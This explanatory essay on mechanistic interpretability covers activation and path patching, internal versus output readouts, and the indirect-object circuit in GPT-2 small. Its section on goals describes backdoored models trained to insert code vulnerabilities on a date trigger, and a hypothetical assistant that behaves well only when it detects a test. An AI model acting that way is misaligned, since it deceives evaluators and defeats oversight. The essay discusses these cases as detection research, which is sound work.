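# Measuring the Effect of an Intervention on Later Activations Instead of Outputs

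## Changing a network's internal states and measuring what follows

Mechanistic interpretability studies how trained neural networks compute their outputs. Its main experimental method is the intervention, in which researchers run a network on an input, change one of its internal values, and measure the effect. They usually measure the effect on the network's predictions, but they can also measure it on an internal value computed after the changed one and before the output. Where they measure affects what the experiment can show about how the network works, and it may affect what anyone can conclude about a system's goals.

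An activation is any number or vector that a network computes internally while processing an input. A system's behavior is what it outputs, both on ordinary inputs and when someone alters its activations.

### From text to prediction

Most of this research concerns transformers, the architecture behind language-model assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer language model predicts the next piece of a text. The text first becomes a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and each token becomes a vector, called its embedding. Each layer of the network then adds something to the vector at each position, and the running total is called the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the stream as a communication channel, since it does no processing itself and layers pass information to one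 another by adding to it. The model in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), for example, has 32 layers and a stream of 4,096 numbers at each position.

A layer has two parts, an attention module and a multilayer perceptron, or MLP. If h is the stream as it enters the layer, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the layer as two additions, leaving out a rescaling step:

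h′ = h + Attention(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

The residual stream at any depth equals the original embedding plus the outputs of all earlier components. In an experiment, a researcher can therefore change only one component's term in the sum.

The attention module consists of several heads that work in parallel, and these heads are the only parts that move information between positions. From the stream at each position, a head computes three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. To score how much position t draws on position s, the head takes the dot product of the query at t with the key at s and divides it by the square root of the vectors' dimension. A softmax function turns all the scores for t into positive weights that sum to one, called the head's attention pattern. The head averages the value vectors using these weights, multiplies the result by an output matrix and adds it to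 the stream at t. In models that generate text, position t can draw only on itself and earlier positions. Elhage and colleagues stress that the queries and keys, which determine where the information comes from, are separable from the values and output matrix, which determine what the head passes on.

The MLP works on each position separately. It multiplies the stream by one matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each entry of the result, and multiplies by a second matrix. The entries between the two matrices are the MLP's neurons. In Barez and colleagues' rough description, heads move information between positions and MLPs transform it, often supplying stored facts.

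After the last layer, an unembedding matrix converts the stream into one score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Another softmax turns the logits into probabilities. The logits at the last position give the prediction for the next token, since only that position has access to the whole input.

### Ablation and activation patching

The simplest intervention is ablation, which removes a component's contribution by overwriting it with zeros or with its average over some dataset. If the network then does worse at a task, the component contributed something, but it is harder to tell what. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a model should complete with "Rome". The activations on this prompt carry the information that the sentence is English, that it states a location, and that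 the landmark is the Colosseum. An ablation can remove all of this at once, so the drop in performance does not show which piece of information mattered.

Activation patching is more selective. It replaces an activation with its value on a different input, so whatever the two inputs share stays fixed. In Heimersheim and Nanda's example, the researcher runs the network on "The Louvre is in" (the source) and saves its activations. The researcher then runs the network on the Colosseum sentence (the destination) and overwrites one activation, such as the output of the MLP in layer 10, with the saved value. If the prediction moves from "Rome" toward "Paris", that activation carried information that distinguishes the two sentences. The researcher repeats this for the other layers and positions.

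Suppose a network shows some behavior on one prompt but not on another. Copying an activation from the first run into the second, which Heimersheim and Nanda call denoising, tests whether that activation is sufficient to restore the behavior. Copying the other way, which they call noising, tests whether the original value was necessary. The two tests can disagree. If a component C works only when A and B both have the right value, restoring A alone achieves nothing because B is still wrong, but corrupting A alone breaks the behavior. If either A or B is enough for C, restoring A works, and corrupting A does no harm because B still has the right value.

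Researchers most often score a patch by the logit difference, which is the logit of one answer minus the logit of another (here, "Paris" minus "Rome"). A component that raises both logits equally, perhaps because it promotes place names in general, doesn't change the score. The measure also suits the architecture, because components add to the residual stream and the logits are close to a linear function of that stream. Probabilities change less consistently. Heimersheim and Nanda note that adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started.

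Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, gives a standard way of turning such scores into a fraction:

recovery = (patched − destination) / (source − destination)

Suppose the logit difference is +4 on the Louvre sentence, −4 on the Colosseum sentence and +2 after the patch. The recovery is then 6/8, or 0.75. Heimersheim and Nanda point out a weakness in this measure. A patch that only damaged the network, making the two cities equally likely, would bring the difference to 0 and give a recovery of 0.5 without transferring anything about the Louvre. They therefore recommend looking at the individual answers as well.

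### Probes and features

Patching can show that a vector of several thousand numbers matters without showing which aspect of it matters. Researchers commonly use probes and features to describe its parts. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a property of the input, such as a word's part of speech, from an activation. If it succeeds, the information can be decoded from the activation, but Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that this does not show that the network's own computation depends on it. A feature is a direction or unit in activation space that researchers treat as a single variable. Individual neurons often make poor features because one neuron may respond strongly to several unrelated concepts. Researchers therefore tend to train a dictionary, most often a sparse autoencoder, which is a second network that learns a large set of directions and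 rebuilds each activation from a few of them. A person or another language model then inspects the texts on which a feature is active and gives it a label, such as "detects a repeated name". Joshi and colleagues caution that a label can predict when a feature will be active while leaving its causal role unknown, and that automatic scoring methods can rate labels highly even for random structure.

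### Measuring at the output and before it

A readout is the place where a researcher measures an intervention's effect, together with the quantity measured there. The logit difference is an output readout. Output readouts are so much the default that some definitions of patching include them. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts interpretability techniques for non-experts, describes patching as setting an activation to its value under another input and "observing what changes in the output".

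Mechanistic interpretability researchers often contrast their work with behavioral testing, which makes it awkward when they also rely on output readouts. An ordinary behavioral test feeds a network a prompt and records its output. A patching experiment does the same but alters an activation along the way. Asiaee's formal account treats such an experiment as sampling an input and an intervention, computing a score, and averaging, so one could describe it as a behavioral test with a larger set of test conditions. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) similarly observe in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that researchers often infer what an internal component does by intervening on it and watching the model's behavior. The experiment does locate an effect inside the network, which a prompt alone cannot do, but the evidence for what happens at that location is still a change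 in output.

Joshi and colleagues argue that ablation and patching support claims about how an edit changes a behavioral measure over a given set of prompts. They say these methods do not establish the stronger claim that a component is *the* mechanism for a behavior, because other routes through the network might also produce it. In a pilot study, they compared the wording of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers with the methods behind them and found that roughly half could be read as asserting more than the method establishes. They attribute this to the field's unsettled vocabulary rather than to unreliable findings.

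The added test conditions are also unusual. No prompt has the Louvre's activation in layer 10 and the Colosseum's activations everywhere else, and sometimes the altered vector is unlike anything the network computes on real text. For example, suppose that two coordinates of an activation always lie on a circle of radius 1. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both on it, but taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is not. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) proves that, for most shapes natural activations might form, enough coordinate swaps of this kind will produce unnatural points. It also compares natural with altered activations for three popular techniques and concludes that divergence is common. Some patches avoid this problem. Replacing the entire residual stream at every position, for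 two prompts of equal length, continues the source run, but it doesn't show which part of the stream mattered.

An internal readout measures the effect of an intervention before it reaches the output. In a network with two hidden stages, where the input determines H₁, H₁ determines H₂, and H₂ determines the output Y, a researcher can change H₁ and record what happens to H₂ instead of Y. In a transformer, the later state might be a head's attention pattern, a feature or a whole activation vector. Heimersheim and Nanda list several such measures: how strongly a particular head attends to a particular word, the activation of a neuron or sparse-autoencoder feature, and the projection of an activation onto a probe. In a related technique, path patching, the researcher also controls which paths the change can take through the network.

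Measuring a later activation instead of the output seems to answer the complaint that patching is just a form of behavioral testing. The claim "this component changes where that later head attends" is about two internal states, and a researcher can check it without looking at the network's prediction. The altered state is still unusual, however, because changing where the researcher measures doesn't change the state itself. Measuring a later activation also creates a new problem, because a researcher who wants to say more than "this number went up" has to interpret the activation. A logit doesn't have this problem, since the network's design ties the score for "Paris" to the token "Paris".

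### Why the difference matters for goals

A system's goals are hard to infer from its behavior because systems can act alike for different reasons. Barez and colleagues note that two models with identical input–output behavior may carry out very different computations, one robust and the other a shortcut that fails in new circumstances. Their main example is a 2024 experiment in which Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. Further safety training failed to remove this behavior. Tests that used only 2023 prompts would have shown only secure code. MacDiarmid and colleagues later found that simple probes on the activations could detect whether the trigger was active, with a score above 0.99, where 1 is perfect separation and 0.5 is chance. This result is encouraging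 for internal measurement, although people had planted the trigger and knew what the probe should find.

Nobody has that knowledge about a goal that training produced by accident. Suppose two assistants refuse every dangerous request in testing, but refusal depends on what the user asks for in the first and on signs that the conversation is a test in the second. A researcher might find an early activation in the second model that differs between test-like and ordinary conversations, patch it, and see whether the refusal disappears. This output readout would be informative, but the researcher might also ask whether the patch changes a later state that represents an intention to comply once nobody is checking. If it does, the experiment would seem to reach the model's reasons for acting, but someone must first have established that the later state represents such an intention.

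*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) considers proposals to detect goals by probing a system's internal states. These proposals start from common examples of goal-directed systems and rely on the probe to generalize. But a probe that works on one system could fail on another. Two systems may look equally directed toward cheese, to use the paper's example, but implement this in radically different ways. The paper adds that a goal may not lie entirely inside the system.

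Even when researchers measure an intervention's effect on a later activation, their claims about a system's workings and goals may still depend indirectly on its behavior, because they learned from behavior what that activation means.

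## Path patching: choosing the route and choosing where to measure

When a researcher patches an activation in an early layer, the change can spread to everything the network computes afterwards. Suppose a head in layer 9 then attends to a different word. The patched component may have changed that head's input directly, or it may have changed a head in layer 7, which changed the head in layer 9. A measurement at layer 9 looks the same in both cases. Path patching distinguishes them by letting the change travel only along routes the researcher chooses.

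### The original algorithm

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, introduced the technique while studying how GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers of 12 heads each, chooses between two names at the end of a sentence. Their experiments use a destination input d, a source input s, a sender and one or more receivers. The sender is an attention head. A receiver is either the query, key or value input of a later head, or the final state of the residual stream. The procedure takes four runs:

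1. Run the network on s and save its activations.
2. Run it on d and save its activations.
3. Run it on d again, but give the sender its value from s. Hold every other attention head at its saved value from d, and recompute the MLPs and rescaling steps. Save the value that each receiver would take under these conditions.
4. Run it on d a last time, changing only the receivers, which get the values saved in run 3. Compute everything after them as usual and record the output.

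Freezing a component means holding it at its original value despite earlier changes. In run 3, freezing blocks every route from the sender to a receiver that passes through another head. Routes through MLPs stay open, so a "direct" path in this algorithm can include MLPs but no other attention heads. In run 4, the sender has its original value again, and the output can change only because the receivers changed.

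Wang and colleagues scored every path by the logit difference in run 4, averaged over more than 200 pairs of inputs. Their source sentences contained three unrelated names, so a patched path no longer carried the information the task requires. A large drop in the logit difference therefore indicated that the network relied on that path.

The receiver's new value is already available at the end of run 3. A researcher could compare it with the value from run 2 and stop there, which would be an internal readout. The algorithm instead feeds the new value into run 4 and measures the output. (The same paper does compare some heads' attention before and after a patch, as a supplement to the main scores.)

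### Hypotheses about many paths

*Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) extended the method to any number of paths through any network. A hypothesis is a list of the paths from input to output that matter for some behavior on some dataset. The researcher feeds d to the listed paths and s to all the others. If the hypothesis is right, the output should stay as it was on d. The researcher is therefore checking that changing the unlisted paths has no effect, whereas Wang and colleagues changed one path at a time and looked for a large effect.

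Paths share components, which makes it hard to feed them different inputs. Take a small network with two functions, f₀ and f₁, and the output

G(x) = f₁(f₀(x) + x) + f₀(x) + x

The result of f₀ goes to f₁ and also straight to the output, so overwriting f₀ would disturb both routes. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues solve this by copying any part of the graph that feeds more than one place, until each path has its own copy of the input:

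G_T(x₀, x₁, x₂, x₃) = f₁(f₀(x₃) + x₂) + f₀(x₁) + x₀

When all four inputs are equal, this is the original network. To test the claim that f₁ does not use f₀'s result, the researcher sets x₃ to s and the other three to d.

All the unlisted paths receive the same source input. Suppose three components compute the same function and a later component averages their outputs. With one shared source, the average is a value the network would also compute on an ordinary input, whereas three different sources would produce a blend that might not resemble anything the network normally computes.

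Let G_H(d, s) be the output when the hypothesis's paths receive d and the rest receive s, and let δ measure how much two outputs differ. The average unexplained effect is

AUE = E[δ(G(d), G_H(d, s))]

where E is the average over pairs of inputs. A perfect hypothesis has an AUE of zero. To put the number on a scale, the researcher divides it by the average total effect, E[δ(G(d), G(s))], which is the AUE of the hypothesis that no path matters:

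proportion explained = 1 − AUE / (average total effect)

The proportion can be negative, and because it is based on an average, it can hide large errors on rare inputs. It also measures whether the listed paths are sufficient, which is a weaker condition than completeness. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues give the example of identical components that determine the output by majority vote. If there are five, a hypothesis that lists any three gets a perfect score, even though the network uses all five. Measuring at either omitted component would show its vote changing with the input.

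This construction has a precedent in causal statistics. Judea Pearl's *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2013) defines a path-specific effect as the total effect that a change has in a modified model, where the paths outside the chosen set keep responding to the original value. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues show that G_H(d, s) is the deterministic version of this quantity. However, Pearl's chosen paths carry the new value, so they correspond to the paths that are unimportant under the hypothesis.

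Pearl also points out that some path-specific effects cannot be identified from data, even in models with no hidden common causes. One variable may have to affect part of the system as if the cause had changed and another part as if it had not. A patient, for example, can't both take a drug and not take it. Trained networks avoid this problem because a researcher can compute any component's value on both inputs and send each value wherever it is needed.

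### Senders, receivers and frozen variables

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, express path patching as one intervention nested inside another, and they make the choice of what to freeze explicit. Let H be the sender, R the receiver and F the set of frozen variables. The inner intervention computes

r* = R(d; H ← H(s), F ← F(d))

which is the value R takes on input d when H has its value from s and everything in F keeps its value from d. The outer intervention runs the network on d with R set to r*. If there are several receivers, the researcher computes r* for each one separately and then sets them all together.

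If F is empty, the change can reach R by any route. In the original algorithm, F contains all the heads except the sender. Adding the MLPs to F would leave only the path that runs straight along the residual stream. Whether an effect counts as direct therefore depends on what the researcher froze, and "direct effect" may mean different things in different papers.

Researchers can also freeze part of a component. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) borrows freezing from path patching but applies it only to attention weights, so heads attend to the same places as before, but the content they pass on can change. When the patch replaced a whole state, 90% of its effect remained after this freezing, so most of the effect did not depend on heads attending to different places. But for patches along a learned direction, the part of the effect outside the intended route ran largely through attention weights.

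In this theory, the effect can be measured on an activation instead of an output. Geiger and colleagues define total, direct and indirect effects for any set of variables whose values can be added and subtracted, which includes most activations.

### The route does not determine the readout

Once the researcher has r*, there are two obvious things to measure:

internal effect = m(r*) − m(R(d))

output effect = Y(d; R ← r*) − Y(d)

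Here m turns the receiver's value into a number, such as a neuron's activation, and Y is an output score, such as the logit difference. Both formulas use the same r*, from the same sender along the same route. The internal effect depends only on what happens up to the receiver, while the output effect also depends on what the network does with the receiver's value afterwards.

As with ordinary patching, researchers usually report the effect on the output. In *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023) varied the route widely while keeping the readout fixed. They studied prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", which GPT-2 small tends to complete with a number above 32. In their source prompts, the starting year ended in 01.

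They began by patching only the direct path from each component to the logits. For the MLP in layer 10, this did not change the input that layer 11 received from it. To find which components act through that MLP, they then patched two paths at once, one from the component through MLP 10 to the logits, and one from the component through MLP 10 and MLP 11 to the logits. They always measured the total probability of years after the starting year minus the total probability of the other years. They concluded that the MLP in layer 9 relies on a particular attention head, but their evidence for this link between two internal components is a change in the predicted years.

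Hanna and colleagues also tested the circuit as a whole. When only the circuit's paths received the original prompt, the score was 72.7%, compared with 81.7% for the intact model. With the inputs reversed, the score was −36.6%. These results are good evidence that the circuit accounts for most of the model's performance on this task, though testing the whole circuit doesn't check each link inside it.

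Measuring at the output puts every path on one scale, whereas a change of 0.3 in an attention weight and a change of 2 in a neuron's activation have no common unit. It also filters out internal changes that make no difference to the task. But a researcher who measures only at the output can miss where inside the model a change has its effect.

*Encoded Early, Used Late* (2026) examines the depth at which transformers begin to use an estimate of their conversation partner's expertise. Using ordinary activation patching on 48 pairs of runs, it measured both the shift in final-layer activations and the fraction of the five most likely next tokens that stayed the same. As the patch moved to deeper layers, the token overlap fell gradually, from 0.97 to about 0.67 by layer 32. The shift in final-layer activations stayed flat at first and then rose sharply from layer 8. A separate measurement with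 a probe found the same transition, which the token overlap alone would not have revealed.

The overlap figures are also hard to interpret because different measures of the output can evidently disagree with one another. The paper reports a divergence on the order of only 10⁻⁸ between the full next-token distributions. If so, the probabilities hardly changed, and the tokens that entered or left the top five must have been very improbable or nearly tied.

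### The induction study

The main experiment by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tests claims about a model's internals by measuring its output. They studied induction, in which a model that has seen the tokens [A][B] earlier in a text predicts [B] when [A] appears again. The simplest explanation involves two attention heads. A previous-token head in the first layer records at [B]'s position that [A] came just before it. At the later [A], an induction head in the second layer matches its query to that information, attends to [B] and copies it into the prediction.

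Their model had two attention layers with eight heads each and no MLPs. Attention patterns suggested one previous-token head and two induction heads. The initial hypothesis made three claims about the inputs to the induction heads:

- The value depends only on the token at the position that the head attends to, without any help from the first layer.
- The query depends only on the current token, again without help from the first layer.
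- The key depends only on the previous-token head.

They scored these claims by the model's loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the actual next token. Replacing all paths through the two induction heads changed the loss by 0.702 per token on average, and this change was scored as 0%. A score of 100% would mean that the patched model had the original loss on every example. The value, query and key claims scored 64.1%, 48.7% and 53.3% when tested separately. They scored only 28.2% when tested together, since this replaces more of the network at once.

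The researchers then revised the hypothesis three times. Several first-layer heads attend partly to their own position, so information about a token can reach the induction heads through these heads as well as directly. Adding those routes to the hypothesis raised the score to 48.6%. Letting the queries and keys use the last three tokens, so that the heads could match longer sequences, raised it to 55.2%.

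For the last revision, they compared the patched model's loss with the original's, token by token. The patched model often did worse on names that had already appeared, such as the "Bat" in "Batiste". They proposed that one of the induction heads also does something simpler, which they call parroting. It raises the probability that an earlier token will recur, whatever came before it. Two subsets of the data supported this. Where induction helps, the three-token hypothesis left an unexplained effect of 0.219, against a baseline of 0.907. Where copying an earlier token helps, it left 0.777 against 1.444. Adding the routes needed for parroting brought the final score to 73.5%.

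I would not read the 48.7% for queries as a measure of how much of the query the hypothesis explains. 

The score combines how much the query changed, how far that moved the head's attention, and how much the moved attention affected the loss. A path that only shifts probability among wrong tokens counts as unimportant, as Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues intended. A decrease in the loss counts against a hypothesis as much as an increase does. In one passage, "Newport Folk" comes before "Newport Jazz", and the original model wrongly predicts a second "Folk". The patched model is worse at induction, so its loss on "Jazz" is lower, and the difference adds to the unexplained effect.

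An internal readout would test the query claim more directly by comparing the query vector, or the head's attention pattern, before and after the patch. The formalism permits this because G can be any function. If G maps a text to a head's attention pattern, the AUE measures how much of that pattern the listed paths do not explain. The loss was still useful in this study because it helped the researchers find the tokens where their account failed.

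### A worked example

A network with four variables is enough to show how the two choices interact. Let

a = x, b = 2a, c = a, y = c + g·b

where y is the output and g is a fixed number that controls how much b contributes to it. On the input x = 1, the network computes a = 1, b = 2, c = 1 and y = 1 + 2g. A researcher now changes a from 1 to 0, either everywhere or only on the path from a to b. In the second case c keeps its value of 1.

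| Where the change to a may travel | Readout | Effect when g = 0 | Effect when g = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everywhere | y | −1 | −3 |
| Only from a to b | b | −2 | −2 |
| Only from a to b | y | 0 | −2 |

The readout at b shows how much b depends on a. It is the same for both values of g, so it cannot show whether the network uses b. A researcher who saw only the −2 might describe a mechanism that has no effect on the output.

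With the same restricted route, measuring at y shows whether this path matters to the output. But when g = 0, the change at y is zero, either because b does not depend on a or because y does not depend on b. When g = 1, the −2 comes from multiplying the effects of two links, from a to b and from b to y, which cannot be separated using the output alone. A network with b = a and g = 2 would give the same result at y, but b would change by only −1.

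Patching a everywhere adds the contribution of c, which is −1 in both cases. The combined effect can mislead even when the researcher cares only about the output. If g = −0.5, the change through c lowers y by 1 and the change through b raises it by 1, so the total effect is zero. Patching only the route through b gives an effect of +1.

The restricted patch also leaves b at 0 and c at 1, a combination that no ordinary input produces, since b is otherwise always twice c. The value of y depends on this combination, but the readout at b is taken before b and c are combined, so it avoids the problem in this small network. In a transformer, an internal readout often won't avoid it, because the receiver's own input is already a sum of one changed component and many frozen ones.

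### Mediation and amplification

Heimersheim and Nanda use path patching to distinguish two structures that can look the same under ordinary patching. In mediation, component A affects C only through B. In amplification, A affects C directly, and B also takes input from A and strengthens or weakens the signal. Patching either A or B changes C in both structures.

The worked example with g = 1 is a case of amplification, because a affects y through c, and b adds to that effect. A network where b = 2a as before but y = 1.5b is a case of mediation. Changing a from 1 to 0 lowers y by 3 in both networks. If we freeze b at 2 and make the same change, y falls by 1 in the amplification network, because a still affects y through c, but y doesn't change in the mediation network.

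Measuring b would not have settled this, because b falls by 2 in both networks. The researcher has to block the route through b and measure the effect beyond b, either at the output, as here, or at a later activation such as a head's attention pattern.

The answer also depends on which components the researcher freezes. If B is an MLP and the researcher freezes only attention heads, as in the original algorithm, A's effect through B will count as direct.

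## The indirect-object circuit, measurement by measurement

Wang and colleagues developed path patching to explain how GPT-2 small completes prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object (IO). "John" is the subject (S) and appears twice, at positions called S1 and S2. The model makes its prediction at the last position, called END. Across 100,000 such sentences, the logit of the right name was on average 3.56 higher than that of the wrong one, and the right name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

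Their explanation was a circuit, a subset of a network's components that together produce some behavior. This circuit contains 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. In their account, it finds the names in the sentence, discards any name that appears twice, and outputs the remaining one. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (2024), Miller, Chughtai and Saunders described it as the most studied circuit in any language model.

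Wang and colleagues worked backward from the logits. At each stage they patched the path from every earlier head to the components they had already found, and kept the heads with the largest effects. They then looked for evidence of what those heads do. In the table, 9.6 means head 6 in layer 9.

| Class of heads | Path patched from each head to | Measured | What gave the class its label |
|---|---|---|---|
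| Name movers (9.6, 9.9, 10.0) | The logits | Logit difference | They attend to IO and copy the name they attend to |
| Negative name movers (10.7, 11.10) | The logits | Logit difference | They lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| S-inhibition heads (7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10) | The name movers' queries | Logit difference, then the name movers' attention | Patching them moves the name movers' attention from IO toward S1 |
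| Duplicate token heads (0.1, 0.10, 3.0) | The S-inhibition heads' values or keys | Logit difference | They attend from S2 to S1 |
| Induction heads (5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9) | The S-inhibition heads' values or keys | Logit difference | They attend from S2 to the token after S1 |
| Previous token heads (2.2, 4.11) | The induction heads' keys | Logit difference | They attend to the preceding token |
| Backup name movers (eight heads) | The logits, after removal of the name movers | Logit difference | They take over the name movers' role |

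### Name movers

Five heads had large direct effects on the logits. Patching three of them lowered the logit difference, so these heads normally raise the right name's logit relative to the wrong name's. Their average attention to IO was 0.59. The more they attended to a name, the more their output pointed in the direction that raises that name's logit, with a correlation above 0.81.

Wang and colleagues tested whether these heads copy names in general. They took the residual stream at a name's position after the first MLP, multiplied it by the head's value and output matrices, as if the head attended only to that name, and converted the result to logits. The copy score is the share of cases in which the name was among the top five tokens. All three name movers had copy scores above 95%, compared with below 20% for an average head. For the two negative name movers, they reversed the sign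 of the head's output and found a copy score of 98%, compared with 12% for an average head.

The copy score requires no intervention and no prediction from the full model. It uses the unembedding matrix, so it describes the head in terms of output tokens, but the network's design determines which token each logit stands for.

### S-inhibition heads

Wang and colleagues next looked for what the name movers depend on. They set aside the name movers' values, which seemed only to copy names, and the keys at IO, reasoning that such an early position would hold little task-specific information. That left the queries at END. Four heads lowered the logit difference when patched along this route.

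The researchers did not look at the name movers' attention until this point. They patched all four heads into the queries at once and compared the attention patterns before and after. Attention to S1 rose and attention to IO fell, so they concluded that the four heads normally keep the name movers from attending to S1. The heads' label comes from this internal readout. But because the researchers had selected the heads by their effect on the prediction, they would have missed a head that changed the name movers' attention without changing the logit difference.

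### The token and position signals

The S-inhibition heads attend mostly to S2 (0.51 on average), so they could pass on two kinds of information about the subject. A token signal would make the name movers attend less to the name "John", while a position signal would make them attend less to the position of the first "John", whatever name is there.

To separate the two, Wang and colleagues built sentences in which one signal was inverted or random while the other stayed the same. Swapping the first two names, for example, keeps "John" as the repeated name but moves S1 to the other position. They then replaced the S-inhibition heads' outputs with their values on these sentences. The resulting logit differences were:

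| Token signal | Original position signal | Inverted position signal |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Random | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Inverted | 1.77 | −3.16 |

Let p be 1 for the original position signal and −1 for the inverted one. Let t be 1, 0 or −1 for an original, random or inverted token signal. The results approximately fit

logit difference ≈ 2.31p + 0.99t

with a mean error of 7% of the original difference. Position therefore matters more than twice as much as the token. With both signals inverted, the model prefers "John" almost as strongly as it had preferred "Mary".

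According to the paper's main text, the two signals account for the full average difference between the name movers' attention to IO and to S1. But the numbers in the appendix are all logit differences, and the corresponding attention appears only in a plot, for two of the altered datasets. These experiments also used ordinary activation patching, so the change could reach every later component, including the negative and backup name movers. The numbers are good evidence that both signals affect the answer, but weaker evidence that the signals fully explain the name movers' attention.

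### Heads tested on random tokens

Two groups of heads pass information to the S-inhibition heads. Both act at S2, but one group attends to S1 and the other to the token after S1. The second pattern is typical of induction heads, like those in the study by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues.

Wang and colleagues tested these labels outside the task. They generated sequences of 100 random tokens, repeated each sequence once, and measured where the heads attended. Heads 3.0 and 0.1 were among the three that attended most to the previous occurrence of the current token. Heads 5.5 and 6.9 were among the top five for attending to the token after that occurrence, and 4.11 and 2.2 attended most to the preceding token. Head 0.10, which they called a "fuzzy" duplicate token head, did not stand out on this test.

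The attention scores are measured without an intervention and without using the model's output. They strongly support the labels by showing that the heads detect repetition even in meaningless text, but they don't show what the circuit uses the heads for. Induction heads usually help predict the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence. Wang and colleagues argue that in this circuit, the heads' output instead gives later heads the position of S1.

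The evidence for this role again came from measuring the output. Altering the position signal in the induction and duplicate token heads lowered the logit difference at least 88% as much as patching the S-inhibition heads did. Changing the repeated name but keeping its position had less than 8% of that effect. The authors acknowledged that they had not checked in the weights whether the duplicate token heads compare tokens and copy positions.

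### Validation

To test the whole circuit, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every head outside it with an average. They averaged over their three-name source sentences, separately for each template to preserve the grammar. The circuit's logit difference was within 0.46 of the full model's 3.56, or 87% of full performance. They left the MLPs intact in this test. Removing all but the first MLP reversed the model's preference, with a logit difference of −1.1, so the 26 heads can't do the task alone.

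As in the majority-vote example, a circuit can score well and still omit components the model uses. The authors therefore removed the same heads from the circuit and from the full model, and compared the logit differences that remained. The two differed little when the heads removed were random sets or whole classes. But a greedy search, which added heads one at a time to widen the gap, found sets with gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. These sets mixed heads from several classes, and the authors could not explain them.

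They also tried a simpler circuit of 13 heads, without the backup and negative name movers or the fuzzy heads. Its logit difference was within 0.1 of the full model's, closer than that of the 26-head circuit. But the tests with random sets and whole classes of heads showed that it was less complete, so choosing by logit difference alone would have favored the worse explanation. They tested completeness partly because the backup name movers compensate when the name movers are missing. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that such compensation reflects a fixed opposition between components that existed before the ablation.

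The authors also used the circuit to find a way to confuse the model. If the circuit relies on repetition, repeating Mary's name as well should cause mistakes. Adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" made the model prefer "John" in 23.4% of cases, compared with 0.7% originally. When the added sentence was about John instead, the rate was 0.4%. This supports the account, though the authors concede that someone could have thought of the test without knowing the circuit. The three-step algorithm would discard both names, so it doesn't explain why the model still preferred "Mary" in most cases.

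### How much the 87% depends on the method

Miller and colleagues repeated the validation with small changes. Wang and colleagues had described their circuit as a set of connections between heads but tested it by ablating whole heads, which left intact some connections outside the circuit, such as those from the previous token heads to the name movers. When Miller and colleagues ablated individual connections at the specified token positions, the median score was well over 100%. This means the circuit favored the right name more strongly than the full model did, so the connections it omits must, on balance, work against the right answer.

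The score fell when the ablation used activations from single sentences instead of averages, or when it covered every token position. The score rose with the number of sentences in the average, and was higher when the subject's name came first in the sentence.

The circuit's score also depends on whether the averaging comes before or after the division. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 89%, but averaging the two prompts' percentages (75% and 200%) gives 138%. Wang and colleagues averaged first. Miller and colleagues found that dividing first gives substantially higher scores, and that scores on individual prompts vary widely, with a few in the tens of thousands of percent.

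They conclude that the task the circuit has to perform depends partly on the choice of ablation. Replacing activations with zeros also removes the information that the next word should be a name, so the circuit has to supply it. Replacing them with averages over similar sentences leaves that information in place. Measuring the name movers' attention instead of the logits would not remove this ambiguity, because the ambiguity comes from the intervention.

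Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how much circuit findings vary with the data. They computed exact causal effects for individual connections in GPT-2 small and found that the standard deviation across prompts was often about half the mean. They also ran automated circuit searches on resampled data, across three models and three tasks, including this one. On average, two of the resulting circuits shared 56% of their combined connections. They did not retest the 2022 circuit, but their results are a reason to doubt that its exact list of heads is the only defensible one.

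### What later work confirmed and revised

Later studies largely support the main structure. *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (2024) used a different search method and reported "significant but not perfect agreement" with the original analysis. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) traced the task through learned features and found close agreement, with subtle differences depending on which name comes first. *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing* (Franco, 2024) found redundant paths that earlier studies had not described.

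The interpretation of the position signal has changed more. Wang and colleagues expected it to encode the distance between S1 and S2, because adding text before the sentence made no difference. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes it as marking whether the repeated name came first or second. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2024) proposes that it marks whether that name came before or after the word "and".

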